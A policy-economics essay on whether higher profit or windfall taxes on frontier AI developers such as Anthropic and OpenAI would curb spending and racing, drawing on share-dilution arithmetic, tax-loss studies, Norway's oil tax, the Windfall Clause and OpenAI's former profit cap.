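Supporters of a profit tax therefore have a strong reply to the complaint that it arrives too late. An expected tax lowers the developer's share price, which affects the developer while it is still making losses.

Raising the tax rate from 21% to 31% leaves a company with 69 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79 cents, a cut of 12.7%. Before the May round, Anthropic's existing shares were worth $900 billion, which is the $965 billion valuation minus the new money. If their price had fallen by the same 12.7%, they would have been worth $786 billion. To raise the same $65 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell 7.6% of the company instead of 6.7%. If it had refused to sell more than 6.7%, it would have raised $56.8 billion. The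 $8.2 billion shortfall is most of what it spent on computing for future models in the first half of 2026.

Existing shareholders would also have lost $114 billion on paper. They bear most of the loss from an expected profit tax, and they can't undo the training runs the company has already paid for.

Selling a larger percentage isn't a cost in itself. A 7.6% stake in a company worth $851 billion and a 6.7% stake in one worth $965 billion are both worth about $65 billion, so the owners give up the same value for the same cash. The tax does change the return on the computing that the cash buys, but the earlier calculations for a single training run and a contest already count that. Adding the fall in the share price would count the same tax twice.

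Dilution may also lead founders to raise less money if they and the buyers disagree about the tax. If the buyers expect the 31% rate and the founders are sure it will never happen, the founders believe they are giving up 7.6% of a company worth $965 billion, or $73.7 billion, in return for $65 billion. Dilution can also reduce founders' voting power, but Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the vote on most matters however many shares the company sells. The company has accepted much larger dilution for other reasons. It is putting 5% of its shares into a new charitable fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), more than five times the extra 0.9 percentage points in the example.

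The 12.7% fall is also close to the most that a ten-point rise could cause, because large technology companies often pay much less than the official rate. If deductions and credits kept Anthropic's effective rate at 10%, and the rise increased it proportionally to 14.8%, its after-tax profit would fall by 5.3%. A general rise would also lower other American companies' profits, so investors who sold their Anthropic shares would find fewer good alternatives than if the tax applied only to AI companies.

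A windfall tax would take a larger share of the best outcome than of the average one. Rolfes gives ranges for Anthropic's free cash flow in 2030, with midpoints of about $32 billion in a bad case, $98 billion in a middle case and $192 billion in a good case. Suppose investors put the chances at 25%, 50% and 25%, and the government takes 20% of anything above $100 billion. The tax would take 9.6% of the cash in the good case and none in the other two, so expected cash would fall by 4.4%. Investors who buy only for the good case would lower the price they offer by more than that.

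### When the dilution would matter

For comparison, the next table applies the same 12.7% fall in price to other rounds. Its last two rows are hypothetical:

| Round | Value before the round | Share sold at 21% tax | Share sold at 31% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic raises $65 billion in May 2026 | $900 billion | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI raises $122 billion in March 2026 | $730 billion | 14.3% | 16.1% |
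| Anthropic raises $65 billion after its price has halved | $450 billion | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| A weaker developer must find $30 billion | $100 billion | 23.1% | 25.6% |

The tax costs owners more when the developer needs a lot of money relative to its value. But in every row, funding needs and market conditions matter far more than the tax.

Ordinary price swings are at least as large. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, a fall of 12.9%. Rolfes's June estimates of the company's fair value ranged from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion. When opinions differ that widely, a private company can often find an investor optimistic enough to pay the old price despite the tax.

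Anthropic's November share sale also showed that a disappointing valuation need not reduce the money raised. The $1.5 trillion valuation was a quarter below the $2 trillion some investors had hoped for, but the sale was larger than planned. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company and its selling shareholders sold 980 million at $83, before the banks' option to buy more. Anthropic had little immediate need for the cash. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand.

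#### Weak markets

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). After demand fell short, it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by the start of December it had secured about $11 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) links the cut to a sell-off in AI shares.

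OpenAI's valuation fell by about 11%, nearly as much as a ten-point tax rise might reduce it. In the dilution example, a company raises the same money at a lower price by selling a larger stake. OpenAI did not raise the same money at its lower price, and one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client wanted to take part. Investors objected to the valuation and to how much cash OpenAI uses. If a credible tax threat had added to those worries, OpenAI might have lost some of the remaining $9 billion or so. This is the best evidence that a future tax could reduce spending during the loss-making years, although the fall in demand had other causes.

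A developer can also refuse to sell at a lower price. Rolfes (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that advisers gave the company a choice in June between going public in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly rejected any plan to lower the $1 trillion target. A company set on a price might respond to a new tax by postponing its share sale, which could also delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

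#### Repeated rounds

Small differences in share price add up when a developer raises money often. Someone who owned 10% of OpenAI just before the October 2024 round and sold no shares would own 7.1% after the March 2026 round, counting only the dilution from the three rounds in the first table. If each valuation before new money had been 12.7% lower, the stake would be 6.8%.

OpenAI will probably need several more funding rounds. In July, Rolfes used the company's own projections to put its operating cash burn at about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, and estimated about $85 billion for 2028. Including equipment and other investment, Rolfes expected OpenAI to use nearly $110 billion in 2028. If it had to raise that much when it was worth only $300 billion, it would sell 26.8% of the company without the tax rise and 29.6% with it.

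#### Computing contracts that work like debt

*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher 2026) cites a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments. Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest contracts. If a developer owes $50 billion for computing this year and receives only $20 billion from customers, it must raise the other $30 billion at whatever price investors offer, as in the last row of the table.

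Here the tax makes the owners poorer but doesn't slow the developer, which has already bought its computing power. The tax could still make the developer more cautious about the next contract. A supplier might also ask for a larger deposit, because a company with a lower share price would find it harder to raise money in an emergency.

Companies can borrow instead of selling shares. Rolfes notes that Anthropic arranged $35 billion of chip bonds in June 2026. A higher profit tax makes borrowing more attractive, because companies can deduct interest but not dividends. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, the deduction on $35 billion of debt is worth $588 million a year at a 21% tax rate and $868 million at 31%. A developer with losses has to wait for most of that saving, because US law generally limits the interest deduction to 30% of a measure of the company's income and lets the company carry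 the rest forward to later years.

### Evidence from the 2016 election and the 2017 tax cut

Investors respond to tax changes that Congress has not yet passed. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 to cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 15%, and his victory surprised the markets. *Company stock price reactions to the 2016 election shock* (Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler, 2018) compared the share prices of about 3,000 American companies after the election. Companies that paid high tax rates gained relative to the rest, more than a year before the tax cut became law.

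Companies with large loss carryforwards did worse than others, because a lower rate would make their old losses less valuable. So investors had priced in the future tax position of companies that had lost money, as the reply to the timing complaint requires. For a frontier developer, the same effect would soften a tax rise, but only slightly. If OpenAI could carry forward all $29.7 billion of its operating losses for 2024 and 2025, a ten-point tax rise would make them worth $3 billion more. By comparison, a 12.7% fall in a $1.25 trillion valuation is $158 billion.

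Wagner and colleagues also found that share prices adjusted faster to factors that were easy to assess, such as a company's current tax rate, than to complicated ones, such as its exposure to foreign markets. A tax rise that would first cost OpenAI money in the 2030s is hard to assess, so its share price might adjust slowly.

It is less clear that prices move by the full amount. The eventual cut from 35% to 21% raised the after-tax profit of a fully taxed company by 21.5%, and the US stock market rose by about a quarter between the election and the end of 2017. But Blanchard, Collins, Jahan-Parvar and colleagues (2018), in *Why Has the Stock Market Risen So Much Since the US Presidential Election?*, attributed the rise mainly to stronger economic activity and less uncertainty about policy around the world, and gave the tax law a smaller part. Wagner and colleagues avoided this problem by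 comparing companies with one another, but their method shows which companies gained more and is less informative about how much the tax cut raised the whole market.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies whose shares trade every day, whereas OpenAI negotiates its share price with a limited group of investors every few months.

### Investors with other reasons to buy

Expected tax affects fundraising less when investors gain from more than their shares. Amazon is the clearest case. In April 2026 it committed up to $25 billion more to Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital.

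Suppose a chip supplier buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost the supplier $5 billion to make. After tax at 31%, the supplier keeps $3.45 billion of profit on the chips, so the shares could lose 34.5% of their value before the supplier lost money overall. The supplier would still profit if the shares fell by 12.7%, so it might keep paying the old price for them.

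The example assumes that the developer would not have ordered the chips without the investment. If chips are scarce, the supplier could sell them to someone else, so the shares have to be worth their price. Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns a stake in OpenAI, told Gerut that no developer has enough computing to serve everyone who might want to switch to it, which suggests that chips are scarce now. Suppliers would be more willing to overpay for shares in a slump, when they were short of customers. That could keep money flowing to developers when a tax would otherwise hurt their fundraising most.

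Staff who take part of their pay in shares also fund the developer. If the company has promised them a fixed number of shares, they bear the loss when the share price falls. If it has promised a fixed dollar value, it must issue 14.5% more shares after a 12.7% fall in the price. Either way, the sums are small relative to the company's value. Rolfes estimated Anthropic's share pay at between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter. At $4 billion a year, it would be about 0.4% of a $965 billion company, or 0.5% after the fall.

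### Gains that investors don't yet owe tax on

A rising valuation makes shareholders richer during the loss-making years, but US law generally taxes the gain only when they sell. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. If all of that were a gain on shares, Amazon would owe $11.2 billion on selling them at today's 21% rate, or $16.6 billion at 31%. The larger bill gives a corporate investor another reason to dislike a higher profit tax, but it can put off that bill by keeping the shares.

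The top federal rate on individuals' long-term gains is 23.8%. A $1 billion investment that grows 15% a year for ten years reaches $4.05 billion. Paying the tax once, at the end, leaves $3.32 billion, while paying it on each year's gain would leave $2.95 billion. An investor whose alternatives are taxed every year could therefore pay about 14% more for the shares and do equally well. Deferring the tax raises the share price by roughly as much as a ten-point rise in the profit tax would lower it. Today's valuations already include that benefit, so it would not offset a new tax, but it does help developers raise money before they have profits.

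Some of the gain will never be taxed. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they plan to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If they sold those shares, they could owe up to about $26.7 billion in federal tax. Giving the shares directly to a charity avoids that tax, because the donor sells nothing and the charity is generally exempt.

Many large investors, including pension funds and university endowments, are exempt from tax on their gains. Foreign investors generally owe no US tax when they sell shares in an American company. Two of them, SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, helped lead OpenAI's March round, according to Converge Digest. Raising the tax on investors' gains would barely change what these buyers would pay for shares, but raising the tax on the company's profits would lower it, because the company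 pays that tax before any profit reaches them.

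## Check the calculation against how loss-making firms have behaved

No study measures what a profit tax does to an AI race. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary companies with tax losses and from Norway's oil industry, where tax takes 78% of profit and the state reimburses companies for much of their losses. This evidence strongly supports the earlier calculations' assumption that a loss carryforward is worth far less to a company than a refund. It gives weaker support for the idea that companies plan around a tax they won't owe for years.

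### How much of a loss companies ever use

In the training-run example, a developer with a 30% chance of success values its carryforward at about 15% of an immediate refund. Tax returns suggest this is realistic.

Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, used confidential tax returns to follow more than 22,000 companies from 2010 to 2017. At the 35% tax rate of the time, the average company could claim deductions and credits worth 41 cents for each dollar it spent on research. After delays and unused claims, the benefit was worth 39 cents to profitable companies, 27 cents to loss-making companies, and 23 cents to young, small loss-making companies.

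The next dollar of research is worth even less to a company with losses. The 27-cent average assumes that the company deducts part of its research from that year's revenue. On that basis, OpenAI used 38% of its 2025 research deduction immediately, because its revenue covered 38% of its costs. But an extra dollar of research would only have increased its loss, so OpenAI would have had to carry the whole deduction for that dollar forward.

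Pecoraro and colleagues estimate that companies with both unused deductions and unused credits used about 20% of the deductions within five years and 22% before the rest expired after 20 years. Young, small companies used only 6%. A company must use its oldest losses first, so one with years of losses waits longest for tax relief on its newest research. If OpenAI also used only 22% of its deductions, its next dollar of research would save it an average of 4.6 cents in tax instead of 21 cents.

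That estimate may be too low for OpenAI, since losses made today never expire. It may be too high for a risky new developer, because the sample includes only companies that filed returns in all eight years and so leaves out those that failed.

Older studies found that companies used more of their losses. *Partial Loss Refundability* (Cooper and Knittel, 2006) traced US tax losses from 1993 to 2003 and found that companies used 50–60% of them within ten years and never used 25–30%. These figures cover companies in general, including many that do little research. They also include losses that companies claimed against earlier years' profits to get tax refunded, a practice Congress has since mostly ended. *The Implications of Tax Asymmetry for U.S. Corporations* (Cooper and Knittel, 2010) estimated that the lack of full refunds cut the real value of tax losses by about half, and that younger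 companies bore more than their share of the cost.

### Whether companies respond to a tax saving they must wait for

Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, used the tax returns of more than 120,000 companies to study two periods, 2001 to 2004 and 2008 to 2010, when Congress let companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment with industries that buy short-lived equipment. The change was worth more to the first group, because companies normally wait longer to deduct the cost of long-lived equipment. Zwick and Mahon estimate that the change raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in the first period and 16.9% in the second.

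Companies responded strongly to a small benefit. Suppose a company taxed at the 35% rate of the time bought $1 million of computers. Deducting half the cost immediately raised its first-year tax saving from $70,000 to $210,000, but its total saving over six years stayed at $350,000. At a 7% discount rate, the company gained only about $20,000 in present value. Companies seem to have cared much more about the extra $140,000 in the first year than about this gain.

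The table shows how much more each group invested when the present value of its deductions rose by one cent per dollar spent:

| Group of companies | Extra investment |
| --- | --- |
| With taxable income before equipment deductions | 3.8% |
| Without it | About zero |
| Taxable, with few past losses | 5.7% |
| Taxable, with large past losses | 2.0% |
| Holding little cash | 7.2% |
| Holding plenty of cash | 2.8% |

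Companies without taxable income could carry the larger deductions forward, but Zwick and Mahon found no measurable response from them. The difference in response between companies with and without taxable income was already visible within $50,000 of either side of zero income, where companies were probably similar in other ways. That makes it less likely that loss-making companies didn't respond because they had fewer good investments to make.

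They found the same pattern in a separate rule that lets companies write off small purchases in full up to an annual limit. Many companies with taxable income spent almost exactly the limit, but companies without taxable income did not cluster there.

Edgerton (2010), in *Investment incentives and corporate tax asymmetries*, found a much smaller problem, estimating that the tax treatment of losses made these equipment write-offs at most 4% less effective than if every company had been fully taxable. The results could both be right if loss-making companies account for little of total investment. Zwick and Mahon also warn that earlier studies had trouble measuring which companies were taxable, a problem they reduce by using tax returns. Their finding is therefore the better guide to how a loss-making company behaves, but Edgerton's is a reason not to assume that such companies drive the national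 total.

Both studies measured responses to a deduction, not to a new tax on distant profits. Loss-making companies' lack of response has two possible explanations, which lead to opposite conclusions about OpenAI. One is that these companies ignore later deductions because they are short of cash and heavily discount everything in the future. They would then discount the prize as well, so the tax would still deter them, as in the training-run example.

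But managers may consider only this year's tax bill. In that case they would overlook both the deduction and the tax on a 2031 profit, and a profit tax would not change their plans until the first bill was near.

The stronger response from companies with little cash points to a cash shortage as the cause, but short-sighted managers could also explain it. Investors may look further ahead than managers do, as share prices after the 2016 election suggest, but a founder with voting control and money in the bank can ignore investors for some time.

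### Tax and corporate risk-taking

A training run is a risky investment, so studies of corporate risk-taking are more relevant here than studies of equipment spending. *Taxation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Langenmayr and Lester, 2017) compared companies across countries with different tax rules for losses. It measured risk by how much a company's return on assets, relative to others in its industry and country, varied over three years.

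Each extra year over which companies could use a loss to reclaim past tax was associated with 11.6% more risk-taking, compared with only 2.4% more for each extra year of carryforward. The difference fits the training-run calculation, in which immediate cash was worth far more than a carryforward.

Because countries differ in many ways, Langenmayr and Lester also compared companies within Spain. In 2011 Spain stopped companies with revenue between €20 million and €60 million from using past losses to offset more than 75% of their taxable income. Companies just above €20 million then took significantly less risk than those just below. This suggests that even a partial limit on using losses can make companies more cautious, and the Spanish limit was close to the 80% cap in US law. But these were small companies, and the test covers a single year.

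Among companies likely to recover part of their losses through tax relief, a tax rate three percentage points higher was associated with 13.9% more risk-taking. The tax rate had little relation to risk-taking among companies unlikely to get that relief. The first result matches Domar and Musgrave's argument that full loss relief leads investors to take more risk.

If developers behaved like the companies in the sample, a higher tax rate would lead Google to take more risk, because it can use its AI losses immediately, but would have little effect on how much risk OpenAI takes. That counts against using a profit tax to slow the race, although a correlation across countries is weak evidence of what one company would do.

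The best evidence that a profit tax could restrain risky research is *Sharing Risk with the Government* (Ljungqvist, Zhang and Zuo, 2017), a study of 113 changes in US state corporate tax rates. After a tax increase, the average company cut its risk, partly by doing less risky research. After a tax cut, it did not take more risk, which Ljungqvist and colleagues attribute to limits that lenders impose. Loss rules softened the response by letting companies share some of their losses with the government.

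This evidence supports the prediction that a tax with poor loss relief deters risky projects. It also suggests that lowering the rate again would not quickly reverse the effect, at least for companies that depend on lenders. A federal increase could have a larger effect than a state one, because state tax changes are usually small and companies can avoid them in part by moving some activity to another state.

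#### Which loss-making companies suffer most

Loss rules also affect competition. In *Corporate Tax Asymmetry and Market Power*, Choi (2025) used the accounts of US public companies to show that those with the highest markups (prices relative to costs) were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to make a loss than those with the lowest, and used their losses sooner.

After the 2017 tax law introduced the 80% cap, high-markup companies with past losses raised their investment relative to low-markup ones by 1.8% of their capital. Choi argues that the cap cost high-markup companies less because they expected to return to paying tax soon. The same law cut the tax rate and changed the write-offs for equipment, so it is hard to be sure the cap caused the difference.

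Choi estimates that the overall tax penalty is only about half a percentage point higher for the weakest companies than for the strongest. A profit tax may therefore give incumbents a real advantage without deciding the race. Old losses also give some protection to companies that keep making losses, as they did for OpenAI in the training-run example.

### Norway's 78% tax

Norway's oil industry shows how companies without profits respond when the state pays for their losses. Norway taxes oil and gas profits at 78%, combining its ordinary company tax with a special tax on those profits. In 2003, oil companies still wanted a cut to 53% to make new investment worthwhile, according to World Oil's *International politics*. Norway kept the 78% rate and treated their losses more favorably.

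From 2002, companies earned interest on losses they carried forward. From 2005, a company without enough taxable income could get 78% of its exploration costs back from the Norwegian state the following year. A company that closed its Norwegian business could also recover the tax value of its unused losses. *Taxation and investment decisions* calls the three provisions unusual by world standards.

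If a newcomer spent 100 million kroner on a well and found nothing, it would get 78 million back and lose 22 million. An established company would deduct the cost of the well from its profits and also lose 22 million.

If companies behave as the training-run calculation assumes, refunds like these should bring in newcomers that have no other income.

Newcomers arrived, and by the end of 2015, 53 companies were active, twice as many as in 2000 (Offshore Engineer's *NPD*). Companies started only 12 exploration wells in 2005, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *The Shelf in 2005*. Drilling began a long increase the next year and reached 56 wells in 2015, according to the directorate's *Resource report 2018* (2018). Many newcomers were not paying Norwegian tax. The environmental group Bellona, which campaigned against the refunds, found that only 11 of 39 companies applying in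 one licensing round had paid any for 2015.

The refunds were not the only cause. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration* calls the oil price the most important influence on exploration. Norway also started assessing newcomers' suitability in advance in 2000 and opened well-explored areas to regular applications in 2003. But the directorate concludes that the government's measures together had an effect far beyond what oil prices can explain. It can't say how much of that effect came from the refunds, and it was judging its own government's policies.

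When the oil price collapsed in 2014 and 2015, exploration spending halved even though the refunds stayed in place. Companies drilled 36 wells in 2016. The number of companies holding licences fell from 56 in 2013 to 43 in 2017, according to the directorate's *Player picture in the exploration phase*. A refund can stop a tax from deterring a worthwhile investment, but it can't make up for lower expected profits. If investors expected lower profits from AI, that would probably also affect spending more than most changes to loss rules would.

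#### Whether the cash itself made a difference

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance argued in a 2018 letter, *Norwegian tax regime for petroleum exploration*, that the refunds gave companies no advantage in present value and affected only when companies received the money.

If companies cared only about present value, the refund should have changed nothing. But the ministry also accepted that a company without taxable income could previously have lacked the cash to start profitable exploration. Companies had been earning interest on their losses since 2002, yet they started only 12 wells in 2005. Higher oil prices might explain what happened next, but the pattern fits Zwick and Mahon's finding that companies respond much more to immediate cash than to an equivalent deduction later.

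In 2022 Norway replaced the exploration refund with its present 71.8% refund, which also covers the cost of developing fields. Companies carry the other 6.2 points of the 78% forward without interest until they make a profit (Offshore, *Longboat lauds Norway's petroleum tax revisions*, 2022). Longboat, a small exploration company, welcomed the change because it was looking for more sources of finance.

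In 2025, companies completed 40 exploration wells and made 21 discoveries, one of the best results in a decade. But most companies now drill near existing fields, where they expect smaller discoveries at lower risk. The directorate attributes this to shareholders pressing for steady cash. A tax that shares the cost of failure does not force investors to take big risks.

A government can also afford refunds when other companies in the industry pay a lot of tax. In Norway, refunds reduced the tax assessed on companies for 2009 by 9 billion kroner, to 218 billion, according to Statistics Norway's *Tax statistics for companies*.

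Companies in Norway spent heavily before they made a profit, despite a 78% profit tax. But Norway paid back most of their costs, so this is not evidence that the same tax would be harmless under US loss rules.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

The studies allow a rough check on how much a tax might reduce spending. Suppose the rate rises from 21% to 31%, and a developer has a 30% chance of being able to use its deduction in five years. At 21%, the developer keeps 79 cents of each dollar of the prize and bears about 97 cents of each dollar of cost, because the deduction is worth only 3 cents today. At 31%, it keeps 69 cents and bears about 95 cents. Its after-tax costs rise by about 13% relative to its after-tax prize.

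Zwick and Mahon cite a survey that found investment falls by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in its cost, and their own estimates for the largest companies are similar. At those rates, the developer would invest roughly 6% to 13% less. In the contest between two equal developers, the same tax rise would cut investment by about 9% if the winner waits five years for its deduction.

The agreement is reassuring about the size of the effect, but if developers ignore the future tax, the effect is close to zero. Economists also dispute how strongly investment responds to its cost, and most of the evidence comes from companies buying ordinary equipment.

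Frontier developers have far more cash than most loss-making businesses, which could make the effect larger or smaller. Anthropic, for example, has less reason than a small manufacturer to care whether a tax saving arrives this year, so it could give a distant tax bill its proper weight. It could also afford to keep spending if the tax led investors to offer it less money.

Size alone doesn't solve the problem of unused losses. Among loss-making companies no more than five years old, Pecoraro and colleagues found that large ones got 26 cents of tax benefit from each dollar of research and small ones got 21 cents. A developer's chances of making a profit matter more, and Anthropic's are much better than OpenAI's.

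Chip supply may also limit how much developers can buy, whereas the companies in the equipment studies could mostly buy as much as they wanted. If every available chip already has a buyer, a tax that makes developers bid less could lower chip prices without reducing the number of chips they use.

Few of the thousands of companies that Zwick and Mahon compared had to worry that one competitor would take the whole market if they invested less. In a race between a handful of AI developers, however, an independent's spending cut can lead an incumbent to spend more, so adding up the responses of separate companies would overstate how much a tax slows the race.

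A 50% windfall tax without refunds would also fall far outside the range of most of this evidence. The closest case is Norway around 2000, when oil profits were taxed very heavily and newcomers had weaker protection for their losses. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Measures to increase exploration*, exploration was low, especially in well-explored areas, and a few large companies dominated it. We would expect this from the contest between incumbents and independents when a high tax drives out companies with no other income, but low oil prices and the licensing rules may have done as much to keep newcomers away.

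## Judge whether a future windfall tax will be believed

The calculations for the training run, the contest and the share price assumed that everyone was sure the tax would apply. But a developer's first large tax bill may be years away, and lawmakers can change the tax several times before then.

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that adds 10 percentage points to the tax on frontier developers' profits from 2031. The vote is fairly easy, because loss-making developers owe nothing yet. Over the next four years, the successful developers gain customers, money and influence, while Americans elect a new House twice and a president once. In 2031, Congress can keep, cut or raise the tax with the same simple majority that passed it.

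By then, part of the reason for the tax will be gone. If Congress wanted to slow the race between 2027 and 2031, collecting the money afterward can't change what developers did in those years. Lawmakers might still want the revenue, or want to restrain the next generation of models. They may even see a higher rate as harmless once developers have paid for their training runs.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expect that a tax would be much harder to introduce after a company had made enormous profits, because the company could spend so much on lobbying. They also think that mass unemployment and concentrated wealth could create immense pressure to tax or even expropriate the company. They find it hard to predict which pressure would prevail.

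Investors in 2026 could reasonably expect some new tax, but they have little evidence about which one. Bloomberg Government reported in May that nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. Sanders published the text of his bill in June, and by September there was also a bill to tax tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

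### How much a doubtful tax weighs

An extra 10-point tax with a one-in-four chance of applying weighs on today's decision like a certain tax of 2.5 points. In the example of the $10 billion training run, the developer has $90 billion of taxable profit if it succeeds. A certain 10-point tax would take $9 billion of that, while the doubtful one takes $2.25 billion on average. The last row of the table adds the fear of a much harsher tax:

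| What investors expect on top of the 21% tax | Average extra rate | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 points | 24.8% |
| A one-in-four chance of 10 points | 2.5 points | 25.5% |
| 10 points for certain | 10 points | 27.9% |
| A 60% chance of nothing, 25% of 10 points and 15% of 50 points | 10 points | 27.9% |

The investors in the last row think the announced tax will probably never apply, yet it deters them as much as if they were certain it would. Doubt therefore weakens a tax's deterrent effect only if investors mainly expect lawmakers to cut the tax.

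By the same arithmetic, a one-in-four chance of a 10-point rise would have cut the value of Anthropic's existing shares in May 2026 by up to about $28 billion, instead of $114 billion.

The chance of the tax may also depend on the size of the profit. Suppose a successful run earns either $50 billion or $150 billion, with equal chances. If Congress taxes the larger profit half the time and never taxes the smaller one, the overall chance of the tax is still one in four. But the average extra tax rises to $3.5 billion, as much as a 3.9-point tax would raise if it were sure to be imposed. If lobbying protects the larger profit and Congress taxes the smaller one half the time, the average is $1 billion, equivalent to 1.1 points.

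A modest tax could even encourage racing if it made investors think a severe one was less likely. If investors saw a 15% chance of an extra 50-point tax, the expected extra tax would be 7.5 points. A certain 3-point tax that cut that chance to 5% would lower the expected total to 5.5 points, and the break-even probability would fall from 27.1% to 26.4%.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI developer promises, long before it has large profits, to donate part of them if they become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to benefit people worldwide. The promise depends on the developer's annual profit before income tax as a share of world output, so economic growth doesn't trigger it by itself. The brackets work like those of an income tax. The middle column below assumes world output of $120 trillion:

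| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit within the bracket that the developer donates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A developer whose profit equaled 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would donate about $251 billion, roughly 10% of that profit. A developer that earned $100 billion, about what Anthropic would need to justify a $2 trillion valuation, would donate nothing, and one that earned $200 billion would donate $0.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket, and they present the brackets as an illustration.

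Their case for signing rests on how unlikely such profits are. An earlier paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), imagines a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in 2010 dollars. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year forever. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of the promise in 2019 at $649 million. Discounting at exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion, which is still small for a large company. They argue that signing immediately improves the company's reputation with staff and the public, and perhaps lowers the risk of harsh taxes later.

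The cost of the promise rises quickly as the windfall gets closer. For a developer with a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, it would be about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize the problem and call the project time-sensitive. They expect the companies most likely to make a windfall to be the least willing to sign. No major developer appears to have signed, although OpenAI helped pay for their 2020 report.

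The Clause's low cost also gives developers almost no reason to slow down in a race. O'Keefe and colleagues say the Clause should not discourage innovation much, because the profits it covers make up very little of a company's expected value.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is more hopeful. It applies the Clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team takes less care when losing is much worse than winning. If no clear leader has emerged, some version of the Clause could often, in theory, guarantee full safety and raise every company's expected payoff. Rivals would then have a reason to sign together, but they would have to sign early.

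If a company signs the Clause alone, investors may prefer rivals that keep all their profits, so the Clause could move money toward less public-spirited developers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares that rank behind those of new investors. They say the Clause may not be worth pursuing if such perverse incentives are unavoidable.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI limited its investors' future gains but removed the limit before it made a profit. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped the returns of first-round investors at 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit parent. For the investor, the cap worked like a 100% windfall tax on returns above that limit.

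OpenAI (2019) said its cap on investors' returns would let it raise billions of dollars while sharing the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The next year Altman said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that (Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*).

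But OpenAI also said in its 2019 announcement that it might update the arrangement as the world changed, and it did. It negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would rise to 249-fold after five years and 619-fold after ten.

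OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the cap, mainly so that it could raise more money, and it completed the change in October. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024 it said that investors were willing to back it but needed conventional shares at the scale it now required (OpenAI, 2024). Altman wrote to staff the following May that it might eventually need trillions of dollars, and that the cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate but not with many strong competitors (OpenAI, 2025). He also said that more capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier (Fortune, 2025).

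In exchange, the non-profit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that this gave it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The non-profit also gets more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed other parts of the deal, including 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won, but considered the exchange a probable loss for the public. OpenAI has not disclosed its old caps or the full terms of the extra shares, so outsiders can't value what the non-profit gave up. A fixed stake is worth more than the old right if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably less if it makes the vast profits that the cap was meant for. The campaign also worries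 that the tenfold target could lead the non-profit to favor speed when it judges whether a model is safe to release.

OpenAI's explanation is evidence that a limit on distant profits can restrict fundraising during the loss-making years. The company had an interest in saying so, but it also negotiated for nearly a year with two attorneys general to remove its cap. The episode also suggests that such limits may not last, because OpenAI dropped the cap once it needed much more money to keep up with rivals that had none.

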